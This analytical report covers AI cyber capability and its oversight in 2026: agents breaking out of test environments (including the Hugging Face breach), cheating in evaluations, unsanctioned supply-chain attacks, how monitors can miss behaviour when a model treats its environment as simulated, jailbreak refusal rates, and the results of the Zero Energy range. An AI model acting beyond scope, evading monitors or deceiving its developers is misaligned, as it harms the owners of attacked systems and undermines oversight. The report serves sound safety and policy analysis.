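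People who write frameworks had already considered this risk. Rodriguez and colleagues had mentioned attacks that no person decided on, as the extreme case of autonomy. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a separate category for model autonomy, and Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive models to its own framework in 2025. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's safety roadmap included a goal of ensuring that models "do not autonomously cause harm". In March, AISI had released a benchmark for agents that break out of test environments. On 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, four days before Mythos 5 began acting outside its own test.

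These documents mostly treated a model's conduct and its cyber ability as separate subjects. Cyber testers therefore had detailed methods for drawing out a model's skill but far fewer for noticing what else it did. Anthropic had been strengthening its internal security since April, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially outside ones. The company's pre-release checks of model behaviour also gave no warning. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

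### How testers changed their procedures

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. By 31 August it had resumed both. Its internal tests now run with an automatic monitor that blocks an attempt to escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

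- run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation
- have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close human supervision
- confirm that each task is solvable
- tell the model which targets and actions are off limits
- monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop if it leaves the permitted scope

Testers have to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Anthropic's own incidents show why. If a description is false, the model may conclude that whatever it can reach is part of the simulation, whereas an instruction still applies when the network is misconfigured.

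AISI's plans are similar. Its staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation, watch runs as they happen, and check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the remaining work. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, whenever it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

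It is unclear how much protection monitoring gives. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it had improved that system using lessons from the same breach. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in later tests, but a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that check network traffic as well as the model's explanations should be harder to mislead.

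The new rules also make tests less realistic. Attackers have internet access, so an offline test may understate how much a model could help them. Anthropic allows exceptions for its unreleased models if it can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. The rule on solvable tasks is harder to reconcile with benchmarks such as Irregular's FrontierCyber, whose challenges may have no solution. Such a benchmark could be one of the most informative tests of a strong model, but if the July incidents are a guide, it could also be one of the most likely to push the model out of scope.

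### Fewer tests or safer ones

The case for testing less is that evaluators repeat cyber tests thousands of times, and each extra run adds less information but is another chance for something to go wrong. If a model succeeds half the time, 100 runs give a 95% interval of about ±10 percentage points, 400 runs give ±5, and 1,600 give ±2.5. If one run in 1,000 goes out of scope, the expected number of such runs rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 1.6. Few decisions about safeguards depend on narrowing the interval from ±5 to ±2.5. AISI has released a tool that stops an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. The tool is meant to save computing power, but it would also reduce the chance of an out-of-scope run.

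However, developers and their customers will run the same models whether or not anyone tests them. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and the normal safeguards are on. That is plausible but needs testing, particularly as Anthropic had to revise its first account of these incidents within six weeks. Without tests, the first evidence that a model is dangerous might appear on a customer's network, or be found by an attacker who has no reason to report it.

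The argument for fewer runs is therefore stronger than the argument for fewer kinds of test. Most capability tests can continue in sealed environments and be stopped sooner. Tests with open internet access are harder to justify, and should be rare and closely monitored. These limits don't solve the problem of measuring how often models take actions nobody requested, because such actions are rare and detecting them takes thousands of runs. Those runs have to take place in simulation, and a model may behave differently if it detects that the environment is simulated.

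Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. At OpenAI, agents got through a barrier that the company had tested. Containment delays agents and limits damage, but testers also need models that stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI says it is now training for this by rewarding agents that identify a broken task or ask for clarification.

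### What the rules require

Most of the law on frontier AI covers what developers must find out and disclose about their models, with relatively little on how they must contain their tests. The main rules differ in whom they cover and in the consequences of breaking them.

| | Who must assess | For what | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks, including cyber offence and loss of control | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators in most cases under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
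| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk, including some cyberattacks | Mainly the developer, which must disclose any use of outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Severe harm, on lines close to California's | Mainly the developer, with a new state office to oversee disclosures | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
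| White House accord | Six companies that signed on 29 September | Internal controls | An outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |

EU law imposes the most direct duty to test. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance. It defines cyber offence largely in terms of misuse, such as lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and lists loss of control as a separate risk. An agent that hacks a company unasked falls partly under both, so a provider that assesses the two risks separately could miss it, as the developers' own frameworks did. The Act is aimed at models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover a research model that is never released, like the one mainly responsible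 for the Hugging Face breach.

California's approach is almost the reverse. Its law requires developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the tests. A cyberattack falls under its definition of catastrophic risk if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, which fits the July incidents better than it fits an ordinary criminal using an AI assistant. Developers must also cover the risks of using models internally. The threshold is very high, though, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause on models that deceive their developer might have covered the disguised commands at OpenAI, depending on how the state interprets it.

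New York amended its act to make it similar to California's, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days for most incidents. The White House accord provides for more outside checking than either state's act, but it is not legally binding.

### The case for mandates and the objections

The incidents are the best argument for compulsory checks. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not begin its review until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident, which came to light later, had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic might not have looked when it did without OpenAI's disclosure.

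Voluntary outside reviews also depend on the company's terms. OpenAI set the dates when Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could redact non-public information. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledged keeping in mind, while drafting, that companies might stop inviting investigators, but they stood by their conclusions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR deserves credit for its candour, but readers cannot know whether a company has blocked other reviews.

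Investigators' access was improving by the autumn. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff and an extension if both sides agree. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and could take weeks or months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on AI research at Anthropic was separate from its inquiry into the incidents.

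One objection to mandates is that there are too few people to carry them out. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and contrasted them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Another practitioner in the article called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Krell's point applies to a state regulator as much as to METR, since both would have to hire from the same small group of specialists. It is a reason to pay for more examiners or to start with the most capable models, but a weak reason not to require the checks.

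A second objection is that mandatory tests could increase the danger. A law that requires more organisations to run cyber evaluations, but not to contain them, would lead to more tests in less protected environments. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by one contractor. Any duty to test should therefore include isolating the test and reporting what goes wrong.

The third problem is that detailed rules go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A law passed in 2024 might well have approved the same set-up, and would have been harder to change than an institute's policy. Legislators can avoid this by putting only the duties in law and leaving the methods to guidance. The duties would be to assess a model before using it widely, even internally,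 to report serious incidents within days, and to let outsiders investigate without a veto.

For a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $900 million, while a single violation in California would cost at most $1 million, or 0.003% of revenue. A company could easily spend more than that securing one test environment. The state laws therefore work mainly through publicity and the threat of fines for repeated violations. That may be enough for companies that care about their reputation, but it gives a less careful developer little reason to comply.

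## August–December 2026: The highest threshold and the hardened network

On 7 August 2026, less than four weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached Critical, the highest cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. It released Astra in September and a stronger successor in November. Both models broke into a simulated company network that AISI had built without any deliberate weaknesses. During the same months, attackers who used AI tools against real British organisations got in through default passwords and careless settings.

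### Two ways to reach Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- The exploit condition: without human intervention, the model can find zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them.
- The whole-attack condition: given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

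A model that met only the exploit condition would give attackers new exploits, which are scarce and expensive, but a person would still have to choose the victim and run the operation. Software makers can reduce this danger by fixing flaws before attackers find them. If a model met only the whole-attack condition, it could run the operation itself, perhaps without using any zero-days, so it would become more important for each organisation to watch its own network.

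OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the company said in July that the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably attacking hardened targets from end to end. A successor that improved equally at both would probably meet the exploit condition first.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI reached its August conclusion after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had no proof that Astra met either condition but could not rule out that it did. OpenAI had applied the same standard in February when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but the consequences were larger this time. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection against theft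 of the model. Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning during training and testing and alerted security staff to risky actions.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the company had acted on suspicion, the stricter rules took effect 25 days sooner. The earlier start is useful because such a model can do harm before release if someone steals it or it escapes from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. After the Hugging Face breach, the company had also paused some training for two weeks, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

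OpenAI unveiled the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Mathrubhumi. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could have released such a model only if safeguards lowered its rating to Medium. In 2026 it instead judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Judging harm is better than judging capability, but OpenAI gave no figure for the remaining risk, so outsiders have little to check.

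OpenAI did publish some results for the safeguards. On its own set of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse), Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also scans for misuse with separate classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Outside testers had good reason to examine these layers, because when AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber requests "within hours". OpenAI says it fixed them before the launch.

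OpenAI expected the safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A hospital that used Astra overnight to look for flaws in its own systems could find in the morning that the job had ended after an hour.

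OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack targets it hadn't been asked to attack. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July breach, and surrounded them with tempting targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, since a model may hold back in one kind of situation and not in another. But together they make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" without knowing which situations that covers.

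### Astra against hardened software

OpenAI's published evidence for the Critical rating concerned exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had achieved the most serious result on fewer than half of the flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled a newer set of 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra exploited these far more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

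In expert-led assessments, Astra also attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack. When someone opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier between web content and the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

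Irregular, which tested Astra together with OpenAI, also found a large improvement. The percentages below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
| – Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long operations) | 27% | 59% |
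| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber uses real products and plants no flaws in them, so 86 solved challenges are more worrying than 86 solved puzzles would be. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. With 226 challenges, the difference between the models is also too large to be luck.

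The difficulty labels are less reliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that Irregular misjudged the difficulty of at least some of them. The score of zero on Elite challenges is also ambiguous, since some of those challenges may have no solution.

Evasion hardly changed between these two models and was the only skill in Irregular's tests that did not improve, although Rodriguez and colleagues had argued in 2025 that the field was underestimating AI's ability to hide from defenders. The evasion tasks were short and self-contained, so the result is only weak evidence of how the models would perform in a long intrusion. Still, it gives organisations a reason to invest in detecting attackers as well as keeping them out.

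### Do the two findings conflict?

Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but said the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI had given Astra a rating defined by two conditions, both of which use the word "hardened".

The results seem to conflict most clearly on browsers. OpenAI reported an attack that got past a hardened browser's sandbox. Irregular tested a browser with the sandbox switched off, and noted that an attacker would need a further exploit to take over a browser with normal settings. The two organisations may have used different browsers, tools and budgets, and the experts who led OpenAI's assessments may have got more out of the model. If Astra broke a hardened browser once, Irregular's failure to see something similar shows only that Astra doesn't do so dependably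 in Irregular's set-up.

Both findings could also be true under the threshold's wording, because meeting any one of its conditions is enough. OpenAI's evidence is about exploits, while Irregular's sentence is about successful attacks. A model could write exploits for some hardened software and still fail to complete an attack on a target with every protection in place.

Even so, the published evidence does not clearly meet the exploit condition in two respects. The condition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, besides the two zero-days from its benchmark. Irregular's database and phone add to the list, although Irregular evidently did not count them as fully hardened. The condition also specifies "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI's announcement summarised the rating as working "without a person guiding each step",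 which would allow a person to guide some steps. OpenAI may have withheld further evidence because the flaws were still unpatched.

The rating was a reasonable precaution, and if it was wrong, the result was mostly some extra friction for users. It was less clear as a measurement, because a power company that read the word "Critical" in September could not tell whether to worry about undiscovered flaws in its suppliers' software or about a model that could run a whole attack on its network. AISI's next test addressed the second possibility.

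### Zero Energy

AISI published the results of that test, called Zero Energy, on 1 December. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cybersecurity, helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include a workstation reserved for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that detects attacks on individual machines.

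Unlike The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had completed in April, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers. A model started without login details and received only its objective, which was to obtain an administrator's credential for the research part of the network. The tests ran offline, and AISI monitored the models to keep them within the permitted scope, as it had planned after its July incident.

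| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| 95% interval for success rate | – | 72% to 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median of 15.4 hours is a better guide to what a defender should expect.

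With so few runs, either model's true success rate could be below 75%. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which leaves little doubt that the improvement is real. AISI also saw the models work differently from those in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. This matters for how evaluators choose tests, because a list of known techniques could not have included what the models came up with.

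Rodriguez and colleagues wanted tests to show how much cheaper a model makes an attack, and the times and prices from Zero Energy come closer to measuring this than a success rate does. The price fell by 61% between two models released less than three months apart. Calculating the saving also requires knowing what human experts would charge for the same job. If they charged $20,000, GPT-6 Astra would save 98% and GPT-6.2 Astra 99%, so an attacker with a single target would hardly notice the difference. It matters more to someone who attacks many networks, because $10,000 pays for 23 median runs with the older model and 59 with the newer one.

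### A forecast that failed

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* both report that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, was less specific in his public statement: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that, by AISI's own account, progress during 2026 exceeded its forecasts even though it kept revising them upwards. Both statements are consistent with the reported prediction, but neither mentions the end of the year.

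The timing shows how hard it has become to build a test that lasts. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. If it finished the range shortly before those tests, it began work around June, and a model that could solve the range went on sale in September, before the range was ready. At the rate AISI estimated in February, cyber time horizons double in slightly less than five months, so evaluators who design a new range around the best model they know of will tend to finish it too late.

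Evaluators can still use Zero Energy to compare strong models by speed and price, but no longer by whether they succeed. AISI plans a version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, and stronger separation between the network's parts.

### How far the result reaches

AISI described conditions that limit what anyone can infer from the test, and they do not all point in the same direction.

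| Condition | What it means for the result |
|---|---|
| The models ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards | Ordinary users of the released models should not get the same help |
| Nobody watched the network or responded to alerts | The test does not show whether the models could get past a security team |
| A misconfigured router gave access to internal systems | The models did not have to break in from outside |
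| AISI had turned off a Windows protection for stored credentials and used patches from before September | A fully protected, up-to-date network might have held out longer |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Most real networks are larger and messier, with more to search but also more weak points |
| No person helped the models | A skilled attacker using the same models might do better |

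The router fault is the most awkward of these, because AISI meant to build a network with no easy way in. The fault removed a stage of the attack that might have stopped some runs, but it does not explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, presumably with the same access, and the Astra models still had no passwords. The fault is also realistic, since AISI's own review missed it. Diario TI, citing another outlet, says that the NCSC had also examined the design and found no complete route to the objective. A company that relies on a similar review now has less reason to be confident that its network has no such route.

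The lack of a security team matters more for estimating danger. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. Suppose a company's security staff work nine to five on weekdays and nobody checks alerts outside those hours. An attack that starts as they leave on a Tuesday has 16 hours, which is just enough for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run but not for GPT-6 Astra's. An attack that starts as they leave on a Friday has 64 hours, which is enough for either. The faster model can therefore finish overnight on a weeknight, which makes round-the-clock monitoring more valuable even if models get no better at hiding.

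Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results are the best public evidence for the whole-attack condition, because the models received only a goal and invented much of their method. But the models started inside the network, so the attack was not complete from end to end. Irregular's finding also still holds, because the network had a protection turned off and old patches, so it was not fully hardened. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stronger safeguards, as reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

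### What the NCSC told organisations to do

The NCSC published its own response on the same day. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh wrote that the progress of AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He advised them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. His practical advice was to:

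- disconnect from the internet whatever does not need to be there, and keep a record of what remains and who is responsible for it
- fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days
- monitor continuously, and plan how to isolate and restore systems after an attack
- replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside
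- use passkeys or a second proof of identity, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack

Haigh said that Zero Energy did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought the newest models might be able to break into some British companies' networks unaided, and called this "perhaps likely" given the security the NCSC usually finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

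Zero Energy is the strongest evidence so far for those who want to prepare fully for much more capable systems. In every attempt, a model that OpenAI had already put on sale compromised a network that followed many of the usual best practices. People who would fix the basics first can fairly reply that AISI left out one of the basics, someone to respond to alerts. But including that makes their advice more expensive to follow. Patching, passwords and backups are fairly cheap, while most small organisations can't afford a team that watches a network day and night.

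The advice favours the basics, and Haigh acknowledged that none of it was new. But he had shortened the deadline for repairing flaws to hours, which leaves little time to check that an update won't break anything. For many organisations, disconnecting an old system will be more realistic than patching it that quickly.

### Open models during 2027

OpenAI's safeguards do not cover open-weight models. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that these trail the best models by four to six months, and concluded that models comparable to Astra would probably become openly available during 2027. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release gives early January to early March 2027, and counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's gives mid-March to mid-May. AISI had earlier cautioned about sudden jumps, so Haigh's looser "during 2027" is the safer forecast.

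The forecast gives supporters of full preparation a fairly specific date from a government agency, which they lacked in 2025. A company that started to prepare on the day of Haigh's post might have only one to three months before the first such model appeared, too little time for a three-year replacement programme. But an organisation can change its default passwords in an afternoon and take an unneeded server off the internet in a day. The shorter the warning, the more supporters of the two views agree on the first steps, although only supporters of full preparation would also pay now for the programme that finishes in 2029.

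### What attackers were doing in late 2026

The attacks the NCSC has recorded look very different from the tests. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the centre had recorded several incidents since September in which attackers used autonomous penetration-testing tools. Security teams use these tools to probe their own defences, and some are free to download. The attackers got into organisations' systems and disrupted their work.

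The attackers relied on default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak points in the interfaces through which programs exchange data. They did not need zero-days. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* (ARTEX is one of the free tools) reports that the NCSC found they were not exploiting even known vulnerabilities that victims had neglected to patch. The difference was speed, since a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years could now come to light within minutes. The security company Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running tools of this kind, though some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

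This is good evidence for fixing the basics first. Changing passwords, checking configurations and removing unnecessary internet access would have stopped these attacks, whereas patching within hours would not have, because there was nothing to patch.

The wider figures show the same pattern. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises the NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, which covers the year to the end of August. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a weakness in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. The intruders at Target in 2013 used at least two of these methods.

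The NCSC expected this to continue. It thought AI was more likely to improve and extend existing techniques than to find entirely new vulnerabilities, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques* reports. Astra's zero-days do not refute this forecast, because it concerns what attackers will use rather than what models can do, and an attacker who can log in with a default password has no reason to pay for original research.

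But the record is a weak guide to 2027 for two reasons. The NCSC hears only about attacks that someone notices, and a tool that tries thousands of passwords is easier to notice than a careful intruder. The attackers also used weak models. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* says they combined the tools with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Google's 12,000 records of misuse had the same limitation in 2025.

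Price probably didn't stop attackers from doing more. A gang that could collect even a tenth of the $0.8 million loss in Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario would readily pay $168. More likely, attackers lacked access to a model like Astra without its safeguards, and still had plenty of easy victims. Open-weight models would give them that access. If organisations followed the NCSC's advice, there would be fewer easy victims, and the remaining attackers would have more reason to use the stronger models.

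How much this matters to an organisation depends on who wants to attack it. Attackers who scan thousands of networks for an easy way in usually move on from those with basic defences, so these defences give a small retailer most of its protection. A power company targeted by a hostile state cannot expect its attackers to move on, and neither can a research firm like the one in Zero Energy. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC warned about such targets and considered China best placed to attack them. For these organisations, the easy attacks of late 2026 are weak evidence that basic defences will be enough.

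In late November, an AI-assisted attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. On the fifth day, millions of claimants still could not use many of its online services, and the government had not said who was responsible. Neither side of the dispute can cite the attack as support until it is clear how the attackers got in.

Organisations also cannot expect automated defence to arrive first. The NCSC's Project DROMOS found hundreds of potential problems in government code during a pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, so defenders are gaining from the same models. But in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defence might struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks. The obstacle he described was mostly organisational, because a defender must first show that an automatic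 action will not damage the business, while an attacker can let an agent try anything. Cyber Shield, the UK's planned national automated defence system, is a five-year programme, and Chismon advised organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way in the meantime.
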